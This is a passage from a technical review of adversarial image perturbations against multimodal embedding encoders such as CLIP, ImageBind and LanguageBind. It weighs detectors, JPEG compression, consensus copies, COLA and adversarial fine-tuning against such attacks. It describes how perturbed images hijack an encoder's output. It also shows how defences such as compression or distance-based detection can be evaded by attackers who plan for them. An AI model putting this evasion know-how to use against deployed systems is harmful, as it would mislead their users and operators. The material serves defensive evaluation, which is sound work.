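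Another possibility is that equal alignment does not mean equal content. The cosine between an embedding z and a target t splits into a part along the modality axis and a remainder:

$$z\cdot t=(z\cdot\hat g)(t\cdot\hat g)+z_\perp\cdot t_\perp$$

Here z_⊥ and t_⊥ are the two embeddings with their components along the axis removed. The first term mostly reflects what texts have in common, so anything specific to the target, such as a tiger, has to come mainly from the remainder. The table applies this to an alignment of 0.5, using the positions from the CLIP illustration.

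| Position of the perturbed image | Part along the axis | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Average image (−0.38) | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| Average text (+0.43) | +0.19 | 0.31 |

The embedding on the image side has a remainder more than twice as large. It needs more of the target's specific content to reach the same cosine. This should help with any captioner, whatever its training data.

This can only be part of the explanation. The TextCap percentages again come from the best level for each version, so an attack on the text side could have made up for the smaller remainder by reaching higher alignment. A larger remainder should also have helped in image search, but the results there were mixed. Sawai and Zhou could test the idea by comparing images with equal remainders instead of equal cosines.

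### What to record besides cosine

For every alignment value, the evaluator should record the target input, its modality, and the average cosines of unrelated inputs and of genuine matches with that target. In the tiger example, a cosine of 0.55 would be well above that of a genuine match if the target were the phrase, but about halfway between the averages for unrelated inputs and genuine matches if the target were the generated picture.

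Three more measurements describe where each perturbed image's embedding lies. The first is its position on the modality axis, measured from the average clean image in standard deviations of the clean images. The point halfway to the text mean is more than nine standard deviations away in CLIP but only about four in ImageBind. The second is the alignment that remains after subtracting the part along this axis, which helps to separate movement toward the target's content from movement toward texts in general. The third is the cosine similarity with several genuine images of the target, which shows whether the embedding also resembles real examples. This matters for generators and for searches among images.

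The evaluator should save the downstream system's output for the same perturbed image at each alignment level, and record how many images reached that level. Reporting only the best level would hide any drop in success at higher alignments. If the system has several uses, the evaluation should include at least one task that compares embeddings with text, one that compares them with images and one that generates an output, because an attack can succeed at one and fail at another.

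## Detecting perturbed inputs by where their embeddings fall

An image perturbed toward a text can score higher with that text than any real photograph does, but its embedding usually falls outside the region where image embeddings normally lie. A defender can therefore look for images whose embeddings fall outside this region, without knowing the attacker's target or how the downstream system works. A wider modality gap should make such images easier to find.

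The figures already given for ImageBind indicate the size of the effect. Two photographs have an average cosine of 0.292, so their mean embedding has a length of about 0.54. A photograph and a text have an average cosine of only 0.014. If a perturbed image has a cosine of 0.955 with a typical text, its average cosine with ordinary photographs can be at most

$$0.955\times0.014+\sqrt{1-0.955^2}\times0.54\approx0.17$$

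The perturbed image is thus much less similar to other photographs than a clean one usually is.

### Four detectors

An anomaly detector scores how unusual a new embedding is by comparing it with reference embeddings of clean inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested four standard methods in their study of targeted attacks.

The simplest score is nearest-neighbour distance, measured from the new embedding to its k-th nearest reference embedding. An isolated embedding scores highly. A clean photograph of a rare subject can also score highly if the references contain nothing like it.

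The local outlier factor corrects for regions that are naturally sparse. It divides the density of references around the new embedding's nearest neighbours by the density around the embedding itself, and a score near 1 is normal. In simplified form, density is 1 divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. If the new embedding is 0.9 from its neighbours on average, and they are 0.6 from theirs, the score is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

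An isolation forest builds many trees, each by repeatedly splitting the reference embeddings. Each split picks a random coordinate and a random value, and separates the embeddings above that value from those below it. An unusual embedding tends to end up alone after few splits, so an embedding gets a high anomaly score when the average number of splits needed to isolate it is low.

The principal-component residual uses the directions in which the reference embeddings vary most. If these directions form the columns of a matrix U, and m is the mean reference embedding, the score of an embedding z is

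$$s(z)=\big\|(I-UU^\top)(z-m)\big\|^2$$

The residual is the squared length of the part of an embedding that lies outside the main directions. The method suits the modality gap because, as Sawai and Zhou found, clean images hardly vary along the modality axis. If the main directions leave out most of this axis, a move toward the text embeddings shows up in the residual.

### Reference data and the threshold

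All four detectors need a reference set of clean inputs of the same modality, embedded with the deployed encoder, but they don't need examples of attacks. The reference inputs should resemble those the system normally receives, or the detector will flag ordinary inputs that the set doesn't cover.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues flag an input when its score s_i satisfies

$$s_i>\text{Quantile}(S,\,1-r)$$

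where S is the set of all scores and r is the share of inputs assumed to be anomalous. With 50 inputs and r = 2%, the rule flags the most unusual one. It does so even when there is no attack.

For a deployed system, it is usually better to set the threshold in advance, using the scores of a separate set of clean inputs. A threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores flags about 1% of clean inputs, which may still be too many. If a service receives a million images a day and 100 of them are perturbed, it will flag about 10,000 clean images to catch at most 100 attacks. Setting a threshold that flags only 0.1% requires at least several thousand clean inputs, because 100 are too few to estimate a rate that low.

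### Results for attacks on a single text

The next table gives the average rank, as a percentage, of perturbed images among 100 reference points in LanguageBind. A lower percentage means a more anomalous image. Each attack targeted a single text.

| Detector | Classification | Caption search |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1.00% | 1.01% |
| Local outlier factor | 1.01% | 1.03% |
| Isolation forest | 1.00% | 1.10% |
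| Principal-component residual | 1.00% | 1.07% |

With 100 references, the lowest possible rank is about 1%, so the perturbed images were almost always more unusual than every reference. But the test cannot show how rare such scores are among clean images. Even if an image scores higher than 100 random clean ones, up to about 3% of all clean images could plausibly score even higher.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many attacks passed the detector and succeeded. The table shows attack success without and with detection when the attacker did not know the target's exact wording.

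| Task and collection | ImageBind | LanguageBind | One-PEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, XmediaNet | 100% → 18% | 100% → 18% | 98% → 66% |
| Classification, ImageNet | 77% → 0.4% | 95% → 2.5% | 90% → 14% |
| Caption search, XmediaNet | 77% → 16% | 86% → 3% | 57% → 45% |
| Caption search, COCO | 20% → 10% | 29% → 5% | 10% → 10% |

Detection cut the attacks' average success rate from 93% to 20% in classification and from 46% to 15% in caption search. In audio classification, it cut the success rate from 100% to 21% at a perturbation budget of 0.01.

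One-PEACE benefited least, probably because its clean embeddings are more widely spread, so a displaced embedding stands out less. The type of target also matters. The average classification success of CrossFire, which targets an image, fell only from 35% to 31%. This supports the view that the detectors respond mainly to images whose embeddings leave the image region.

It is unclear how much detection helps. The filter's setting appears to depend on the number of perturbed inputs in the group, which a real defender would not know. In a later test on ImageBind with 16 ImageNet classes, detection reduced the success rate of single-text attacks only from 97% to 89%, whereas in the main experiment the rate fell to 0.4%. The classes or the filter's settings may explain this large difference. Attackers who plan for a detector can also make it less effective.

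### Using text prompts as the reference

A defender can also use CLIP to check images before they reach a different model. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) compare each image with ten texts such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They first calculate the ten cosines for each of 200 clean images and find the combination of cosines that varies most across those images. The value of that combination for a new image is its anomaly score.

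The reported measure is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 50% is chance. For attacks on the classifier DeiT-Small, this probability was 98% with projected gradient descent at 8/255, but only 77% and 79% with two attacks whose changes follow the edges in the image and look less like noise.

These perturbations targeted ordinary image classifiers, so the results do not show whether the method would detect an attack on CLIP itself. Detection also depends on the exact wording of the prompts. "An image with noise" worked, but "A noisy image", which means almost the same, hardly separated clean from perturbed images. Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by their performance on a validation set. They chose how to combine the cosines using results identical to those reported for DeiT-Small, so the DeiT-Small results may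 be optimistic.

### How close an input can get while staying among images

Theorem 1 of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues links detection to the size of the gap. Let x be the embedding of a random clean image related to the target concept, and y that of a random text about it. Their means are m_S and m_T, and their spreads (the mean squared distances from those means) are σ_S and σ_T. The attacker wants an embedding v as close as possible to the texts, but the detector accepts v only if its mean squared distance to the clean images is at most β:

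$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\|v-y\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\|v-x\|^2\le\beta$$

Expanding the first square around m_T, as in the earlier calculation of the starting distance, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|v-y\|^2=\|v-m_T\|^2+\sigma_T$$

In the same way, the detector's condition becomes

$$\|v-m_S\|^2\le\beta-\sigma_S$$

The embedding v must therefore lie in a ball around the image mean with radius √(β − σ_S), which requires β to be at least σ_S. If the text mean is inside the ball, the attacker can place v exactly there. Otherwise, the best choice is the point where the straight line from the image mean to the text mean leaves the ball. With g as the distance between the two means, the smallest achievable value is

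$$\Big(\max\big\{g-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S},\,0\big\}\Big)^2+\sigma_T$$

The attacker cannot avoid σ_T, since the texts differ from one another. The first term is the extra squared distance that the detector imposes.

Suppose the image spread is 0.5 and the allowance β is 0.6. The radius is then √0.1 ≈ 0.316. With a gap of 0.82, the excess is (0.82 − 0.316)² ≈ 0.25. With a gap of 0.40, the excess is only 0.007, so the attacker can get almost as close to the texts as without a detector. A narrow gap therefore weakens this kind of detection, although Chowers and colleagues report that narrowing the gap makes a model's outputs more stable when embeddings are perturbed.

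But an allowance of 0.6 is too strict for practical use. A typical clean image's squared distance from the mean is about σ_S, so its mean squared distance to the other images is 2σ_S, or 1.0 in this example. The next table shows the effect of raising the allowance toward that value.

| Allowance β | Radius | Excess, gap of 0.82 | Excess, gap of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
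| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the allowance is large enough to accept a typical clean image, the excess almost disappears, even with a gap as wide as CLIP's. Average distance is a crude test because it adds up the variation in every direction. A shift of 0.71 along the modality axis would be about 16 standard deviations for CLIP's clean images, so a detector sensitive to this direction could flag an embedding that a test of average distance would accept.

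A narrower set of references would also help detection. With a spread of 0.2 and an allowance of 0.4, a gap of 0.82 leaves an excess of 0.14. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured spreads of 0.15 to 0.31 for images and texts about a single concept in XmediaNet. A defender could use such a set by comparing each image with clean images that have the label the classifier gave it.

The theorem has other limits besides leaving out the perturbation budget. The best v usually does not have length 1. Also, the gap in the formula is the distance between images and texts about the target concept, which can differ from the centroid distance of a whole collection.

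Its condition only partly matches real detectors. If n references have a mean squared distance D from v, the distance d_k to the k-th nearest reference satisfies

$$d_k^2\le\frac{n}{n-k+1}\,D$$

because at least n − k + 1 references are that far away or further. A small average distance therefore guarantees a small nearest-neighbour score, but a large average distance does not guarantee a large one. A similar upper bound holds for the principal-component residual. For the local outlier factor the link is indirect, and for an isolation forest the theorem guarantees nothing.

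Nor does the theorem measure attack success, since an excess distance shared by all the texts leaves a classifier's ranking unchanged.

### Stability under small image changes

Another detection method compares an image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies. For an image x and a set of alterations a, the stability score is

$$s(x)=\text{average over } a \text{ of } \cos\big(f(x),f(a(x))\big)$$

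Blurring or flipping a clean photograph hardly changes what it shows, so its embedding should stay in nearly the same place. The same alteration disrupts the many precise pixel changes that an adversarial perturbation depends on, so a perturbed image's embedding should move farther. A detector can flag images whose embeddings move more than a set threshold. It needs clean images to set that threshold but does not depend on the modality gap.

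The table shows average similarities for ImageBind from two studies. Sawai and Zhou tested images that had reached an alignment of 0.7 with their targets. They used two versions of their attack, so the table gives two values for their perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues ran the earlier test for *Adversarial Illusions*, with a budget of 16/255.

| Alteration | Clean, Sawai and Zhou | Perturbed, Sawai and Zhou | Clean, Zhang and colleagues | Perturbed, Zhang and colleagues |
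|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.93 | 0.49 and 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Blur | 0.91 | 0.19 and 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Rotation, shift and scaling | 0.91 | 0.23 and 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Colour change | 0.87 | 0.38 and 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.97 | 0.40 and 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Change of perspective | 0.84 | 0.21 and 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.32 and 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

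The two studies agree well on average but differ on individual alterations. JPEG compression separated clean from perturbed images very clearly in the earlier study and less clearly in the later one. Changing the perspective was unreliable in the earlier study, where the perturbed images' similarities had a standard deviation of 0.38, perhaps because the random change barely altered some images. Averaging several alterations is therefore safer than relying on one, though with six alterations the encoder has to process seven images for each upload.

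### JPEG compression

A defender can alter every image before encoding it instead of flagging suspicious ones. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, which often includes much of the perturbation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, compression reduced the success rate of attacks on classification from 100% to 5% for ImageBind and 27% for AudioCLIP. For ImageBind, average alignment with the target fell from 0.77 to 0.17.

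When the attackers took the compression into account, their success rates against the protected encoders rose to 88% and 94%. Their images also became harder to distinguish from clean ones in the stability test, with an average similarity of 0.78 in ImageBind, compared with 0.88 for clean images. Testing a defence against attackers who ignore it can therefore greatly overstate its value.

Even without such preparation, compression does not always work as well as in the first test. Sawai and Zhou compressed perturbed images before captioning them. Averaged across alignments from 0.3 to 0.7, the success rates of the two versions of their attack fell from 39% and 45% to 23% for both. They used a budget of 32/255, twice that of the earlier study, and a different measure of success.

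### The consensus defence

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the image with generated copies. Its main version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Small random changes to the code give ten slightly different copies. The downstream system processes each copy, and the most common result becomes the final answer.

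They tested the defence on the perturbed ImageBind images that Zhang and colleagues released, and judged it by the pictures BindDiffusion generated. Each cell below shows how often a classifier ranked the label first for those pictures, then how often it ranked the label in the top five.

| Treatment of the perturbed image | Attacker's label | Original label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
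| JPEG compression | 0% / 2% | 25% / 50% |
| Random rotation, shift and scaling | 0% / 1% | 32% / 56% |
| One autoencoder copy | 0% / 2% | 22% / 47% |
| Ten autoencoder copies with a vote | 0% / 2% | 43% / 68% |

A single copy and JPEG compression each stopped the attack as effectively as ten copies. The vote mainly helped to recover the original subject, raising the result to 43%, about the same as the 42% for clean photographs without the defence. Part of this gain may come from voting over ten generated pictures, since the vote also raised the result for clean photographs to 46%. A fairer comparison would also give the JPEG version ten generated pictures and a vote. For captions, extra copies made little difference.

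The copies can also serve as a stability test. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) reports in its supplement that the average similarity between an image and its copies is 0.93 for clean images and 0.15 for perturbed ones. JPEG compression gives a narrower separation in the same comparison, with averages of 0.85 and 0.15.

Akbarian and colleagues report that the autoencoder's extra running time is less than 2% of the full process. This figure covers making the copies but not processing them. If all ten copies go through the encoder, generator and classifier, they need roughly ten times as much computation as a single image.

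Akbarian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the autoencoder and includes it in the search. Without the defence, most attacks reached an alignment of 0.8 in under 1,000 steps. With it, none did in 3,000 steps, and most stayed below 0.19. However, they note that the autoencoder disrupts the gradients the search relies on. The search may therefore have failed to find perturbations that exist.

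Tests of DiffPure, an older defence that uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, give some reason for caution. With DiffPure applied to LanguageBind, single-text attacks succeeded about 10% of the time in both classification and search, but a stronger attack by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues succeeded 68% of the time in classification and 72% in search.

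## Whether narrowing the gap makes an encoder more robust

A wide modality gap makes some perturbed images easier to detect, but Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, widening the gap also makes rankings less stable when random noise disturbs the embeddings. They propose narrowing it after training. Their result does not apply to attackers, who choose each change to an input. The best-supported methods against real attacks make the encoder less sensitive and leave the gap largely unchanged.

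### The argument from random noise

Suppose an image embedding y is nearer to caption x₁ than to caption x₂, and random noise with the same variance in every direction moves the captions slightly but leaves their midpoint μ in place. Chowers and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that if the offset between the modalities is orthogonal to the difference between the captions, moving y toward the captions along the offset makes the noise less likely to change which caption is nearest.

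The boundary between the two captions is a flat surface through their midpoint, and noise tilts it. A small tilt hardly moves the boundary near the midpoint but moves it a lot at greater distances, so a distant image can end up on the other side.

In symbols, let w = x₁ − x₂, and let the noise change w to w + η. The image keeps its caption as long as (w + η) · (y − μ) is positive. If the noise is Gaussian and η has standard deviation s in every direction, then

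$$P(\text{caption changes})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot(y-\mu)}{s\,\|y-\mu\|}\right)$$

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Moving the image along an orthogonal offset leaves the numerator unchanged and shrinks ‖y − μ‖, so the probability falls.

In a two-dimensional example, the correct caption is at (0.5, 0), a wrong one is at (−0.5, 0) and the image is at (0.1, 0.8). The boundary between the captions is the vertical line x = 0, and the image is 0.1 from it, on the correct side. The image's height of 0.8 represents the gap. If noise moves the correct caption down by 0.1 and the wrong one up by 0.1, their distances from the image become 0.98 and 0.92, so the image gets the wrong caption. If the image's height is 0.2 instead, the same noise gives distances of 0.50 and 0.61, and the image keeps the correct caption.

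The table assumes that the noise moves the two captions by equal and opposite amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate.

| Height of the image above the captions | Chance that noise changes the caption | Distance to the wrong caption | Smallest shift of the image that changes the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.1 |
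| 0 | Below 0.0001% | 0.60 | 0.1 |

In CLIP, closing the gap should help much less, because images and captions also differ in hundreds of other directions. Noise that moves each caption independently affects the ranking roughly in proportion to the distance between the image and the captions. In the earlier CLIP example, closing the gap would reduce the effect of this noise by only about 22%.

The benefit also depends on how the system scores candidates. Some search indexes rank by the plain dot product, so noise e_j on candidate j changes its score by y · e_j wherever the candidates have been moved. Shifting the candidates in such an index would not make the ranking more stable unless the index also rescaled them.

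### The post-processing step

Chowers and colleagues narrow the gap without retraining the encoder. As described earlier, they shift the candidates only by the part of the offset that lies outside the candidates' subspace. If g is the vector from the candidates' mean to the queries' mean, this part is

$$g'=g-VV^\top g$$

The columns of V are the candidates' principal components. Every candidate then moves by g′ toward the queries.

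The two-caption example shows why the projection matters. Suppose the average image is at (0.2, 0.8), so g = (0.2, 0.8). Moving the captions by all of g puts them at (0.7, 0.8) and (−0.3, 0.8). This shifts the boundary to 0.2, which leaves the image at 0.1 on the wrong side. Because the captions vary only horizontally, the projection removes the horizontal part of g, leaving (0, 0.8). Moving the captions by this closes the vertical gap and keeps the boundary at 0.

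With many labels, g′ can be too short to help much, so Chowers and colleagues also tested their approximate version, which ignores directions in which the candidates barely vary. With the threshold at 5% of the variance, it improved robustness to noise on ImageNet and COCO by up to about 10%, with little loss of accuracy.

### Tests with noise, rounding and new wording

Chowers and colleagues define robustness as the share of queries whose nearest candidate stays the same after a disturbance. This measures consistency, so an image that keeps a wrong label also counts as robust.

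They added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings of several public models, 100 times at each setting, and tested image classification and multiple-choice questions about photographs. Robustness rose as the gap closed and fell as it widened, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Other kinds of uncorrelated noise gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10, at a standard deviation of 0.025 per coordinate. This is a large disturbance, since in 512 dimensions it moves an embedding of length 1 by about 0.57.

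Quantisation, which stores each number in an embedding with less precision to save space, is a more practical case. Chowers and colleagues divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal intervals and rounded the image and text embeddings of several CLIP models. Rounding changed the rankings much less when the gap had been closed first. But the range was far wider than necessary. In an embedding of length 1, every number lies between −1 and 1, and with 512 dimensions the typical size is only 0.04. Even with 256 intervals, each would be 0.023 wide, more than half that size. A system that fitted the range to its data would have smaller rounding errors and therefore less to gain from closing the gap.

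Rewording text changes the input rather than perturbing the embedding directly. CLIP-style models can lose more than 6% of their accuracy when the caption template changes. In the multiple-choice questions, Chowers and colleagues replaced the correct answer with another acceptable one and drew three wrong answers at random from the rest of the dataset. They repeated this 500 times, and accuracy rose considerably as the gap closed.

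Theorem 3.4 does not explain this gain. Across more than 400 caption templates, the changes in the embeddings were strongly correlated between coordinates, and Chowers and colleagues acknowledge that such changes lie almost entirely in directions in which texts already vary. If the new answers differed only in those directions, a shift orthogonal to them could not change the ranking. Since the shift did produce a gain, the new answers must also differ somewhat along it. The gain may arise because the shift penalises answers that lie toward the images in general, whatever the photograph shows, much as a hub correction does.

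An extension of the theorem to correlated noise shows that the direction that most improves stability is not necessarily the one that closes the gap.

### Why the result does not extend to attacks

The last column of the two-caption table does not change. The image is 1.00 from the wrong caption at a height of 0.8 and 0.60 away at a height of 0, but in both cases a sideways shift of 0.1 brings it to the boundary. Random noise rarely points in exactly this direction, but an attacker can search for it.

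The same holds for a complete encoder. An orthogonal shift of the candidates leaves every ranking unchanged, for perturbed images as well as clean ones, so exactly the same perturbations succeed before and after the shift. The smallest successful budget ε and the attack success rate at every budget therefore stay the same. If an evaluation found a difference after an exactly orthogonal shift, the likely cause would be a change in the search for perturbations, such as a different gradient scale or stopping rule.

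The shift need not weaken detection either, because a detector can still examine the original image embeddings. Retraining the encoder to bring images and texts together can weaken it, because the theorem of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues implies that an image can then get closer to the texts before a detector based on distance from clean images flags it.

### Accuracy with a wider or narrower gap

Narrowing the gap does not reliably improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Chowers and colleagues moved the text embeddings along the whole offset, ImageNet classification was best with a slightly wider gap, and COCO caption retrieval was best with the original gap. Mager and colleagues' narrow-gap version of CLIP retrieved captions no better than ordinary CLIP.

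Gupta and colleagues trained a small linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, with and without a softmax, and compared the two versions across five collections. The softmax makes all the entries of an embedding positive and their sum 1. RelGap is again the centroid distance relative to the spread within each modality. The retrieval score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct items appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Each cell gives the value without the softmax, then with it.

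| Collection | RelGap | Retrieval from text | Retrieval of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.732 → 0.475 | 0.711 → 0.691 | 0.644 → 0.593 |
| Flickr30k (images) | 0.598 → 0.328 | 0.858 → 0.844 | 0.817 → 0.787 |
| Clotho (sounds) | 0.689 → 0.468 | 0.373 → 0.382 | 0.453 → 0.470 |
| SoundDescs (sounds) | 0.554 → 0.196 | 0.410 → 0.437 | 0.418 → 0.436 |
| AudioCaps (sounds) | 0.468 → 0.217 | 0.584 → 0.584 | 0.439 → 0.440 |

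The relative gap shrank in every collection, but retrieval became slightly worse for images and stayed the same or improved for sounds. The softmax version also measures similarity differently, so the smaller gap may not have caused either change. Fahim and colleagues report better classification from their fine-tuned version of CLIP, but the fine-tuning changed more than the gap.

### COLA: projection and matching at test time

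*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents COLA, a three-step defence that explicitly aims to bring perturbed images back toward the texts. It requires no training.

1. A language model writes descriptions of each class, giving 50 texts per class with the standard template. COLA finds the 256 main directions of all the text embeddings and projects the image embedding onto them.
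2. It makes four altered copies of the image by cropping, flipping or resizing, and embeds and projects these too.
3. It compares the five image embeddings with each class's 50 texts by optimal transport. This method finds the cheapest way to distribute the weight of one set over the other, where pairing an image with a text costs 1 minus their cosine. The class with the lowest total cost wins.

Zhu and colleagues tested COLA on 14 classification benchmarks, mostly against projected gradient descent limited to ten steps and a budget of 1/255. The next table compares it with undefended CLIP and with test-time counterattacks (TTC), a defence that adds its own small perturbation to each image. CW is another gradient-based attack.

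| Test | CLIP | TTC | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no attack | 62.1% | 51.7% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, projected gradient descent at 1/255 | 1.1% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet, CW at 1/255 | 1.1% | 38.4% | 42.3% |
| Average of nine other collections, projected gradient descent at 4/255 | 0.1% | 16.7% | 24.6% |

The size of the benefit varies with the encoder. Under projected gradient descent at 1/255, accuracy on the nine collections averaged 46.2% with the CLIP model in the table, but 20.7% with a version that divides images into smaller patches. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, reduced the smaller-patch version's average to 18.9%.

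The projection brings images closer to the texts, but it probably contributes little to these gains. If a text embedding z lies in the subspace and Π is the projection, then for an image embedding x

$$\cos(\Pi x,z)=\cos(x,z)\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|\Pi x\|}$$

The factor on the right raises the positive cosines, which narrows the distance to the texts, but it is the same for every class, so the order of the classes doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues derive this equation and conclude that the correct class gains a larger margin. That holds only if the correct class is already ahead. After a successful attack, the attacker's class is ahead, and its lead grows by the same factor. In the two-caption example, the projection would remove the image's height and leave it exactly 0.1 from the boundary.

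In practice, the projection can change some results, because 256 directions do not fully contain the text embeddings and the factor differs between copies of the image. The effect is small. On four variants of ImageNet under the CW attack, adding the projection to optimal transport raised average accuracy from 30.7% to 33.0%, compared with 3.3% for CLIP.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the copies, the extra descriptions and the way COLA matches them. The copies probably matter most, since cropping and resizing disrupt perturbations. TTE, an older defence that only combines predictions from transformed copies, raised accuracy under attack from 1.0% to 50.3% on a set of pet photographs, where COLA reached 77.2%. Such protection can fail at larger perturbation budgets. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that TTE's accuracy fell to single digits by 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255.

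The tests also appear to use attacks that don't account for the defence. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients, but they leave attacks adapted to COLA for future work. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a study of a similar defence, describes the attacker's access in nearly the same words and adds that the attacker does not know about the defence. JPEG compression also looked strong under this assumption, until attackers included it in their search. COLA's results should be read as an upper limit on its protection until someone tests it with an attack that includes the copies, the projection and the matching.

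### Adversarial fine-tuning: from Robust CLIP to LORE

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder's response to small perturbations. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that needs no labels or texts, called FARE. If φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ the one in training, FARE minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|^2$$

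For each training image, a search finds the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from its original position. Training then adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement. The loss penalizes sensitivity directly and does not reward moving image embeddings toward text embeddings.

FARE can damage performance on clean images, particularly with large training budgets. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, therefore add a limit on how far clean embeddings may move:

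$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|^2$$

A small second network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each image. Training alternates between updating the encoder and updating these penalties. A larger ρ allows more robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

Under the same limit, a clean image's cosine with any text can change by at most 2√ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a value used in one experiment, this bound is 0.63, about three times ImageBind's typical difference between a correct label and a random one. That is too loose to guarantee that clean images keep their labels, so the case for LORE depends on the measured accuracies. The table gives averages over 13 collections that were not used in training.

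| Encoder | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 54.1% | 39.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
| LORE, trained at 2/255 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 29.6% | 10.8% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| LORE, trained at 4/255 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

These attacks ran for 100 iterations with two methods from AutoAttack, one of which targets specific wrong labels. Because the defence is in the encoder's weights, an attack that follows the fine-tuned encoder's gradients already accounts for it. This makes LORE's figures more trustworthy than COLA's, even where they are lower. On ImageNet at 1/255, the LORE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 41.8%, against 50.0% for COLA under a ten-step attack.

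The averages include some failures. With LORE trained at 4/255, accuracy on clean satellite images fell from 46.1% to 17.7%. On PCAM, a two-class test of tissue images, accuracy was 50.0% on clean images and 48.4% under attack at 4/255, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. PCAM alone raises the last figure in the table by about 2 percentage points.

Fine-tuning may also change the gap. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that the average cosine between clean images and 150 wordings of their correct labels was higher after both FARE and LORE than in the original CLIP. Cosines with correct labels alone do not show whether the modalities as a whole moved closer together. Even if they did, the shorter distance could hardly explain the gain in robustness. In ImageBind, a budget of 1/255 was enough to raise target alignment by nearly 0.5. If the fine-tuned encoders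 were still that sensitive, the attack would erase a typical lead of 0.2.

The clearest evidence that this fine-tuning method can produce robust embeddings without narrowing a gap comes from DINOv2, an image encoder that has no text embeddings and therefore no modality gap. Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned it in the same way and classified its embeddings with a fixed classifier. The larger of two DINOv2 models, trained at 8/255, scored 80.5% on clean ImageNet photographs, 48.5% under attack at 4/255 and 21.8% at 8/255.

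### RLBind: how much does alignment add?

RLBind, Lu's defence for LanguageBind, includes both approaches, so its results help to separate their effects. The first stage is FARE. The second stage adds classification losses for clean and perturbed images, and an alignment term that penalises any change in an image's scores for all the class texts when the image is perturbed.

Lu tested the parts of the second stage separately. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet for encoders trained at 2/255.

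| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LanguageBind | 74.1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| First stage (FARE) | 70.6% | 42.5% | 15.7% |
| Second stage, clean classification loss only | 79.8% | 26.7% | 13.1% |
| With the loss for perturbed images added | 74.8% | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| With the alignment term added as well | 75.4% | 56.8% | 28.5% |

The clean classification loss rewards the model for scoring each image higher with its correct text than with the other texts. Adding this loss raised clean accuracy by 9 percentage points over the first stage but removed much of the robustness. Adding the loss for perturbed images then raised robustness above its first-stage level. The alignment term added less than 1 further point at either budget, and between 0.4 and 2.1 points when Lu trained at 4/255. The smallest of these gains could be due to chance, because the second-stage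 tests used only ten images per class. Even the alignment term does not directly narrow the gap, because it rewards stable scores rather than high ones.

The results for other inputs are uneven. For sounds, RLBind trained at 2/255 raised accuracy at that budget from 19% to 41%, but only from 14% to 18% at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. For video, accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0.1% to 25%. The video percentages are consistent with a test set of only 190 clips, which would make each uncertain by roughly 3 to 4 points.

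Training the whole image encoder improved robustness more than adding the alignment term did. The results above come from LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. When Lu instead trained all the image encoder's weights with FARE at 4/255, accuracy at that budget rose from 21% to 49%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 76% to 77%. FARE uses no text, yet the 49% is well above the 33% that the LoRA version reached with both stages and the alignment term.
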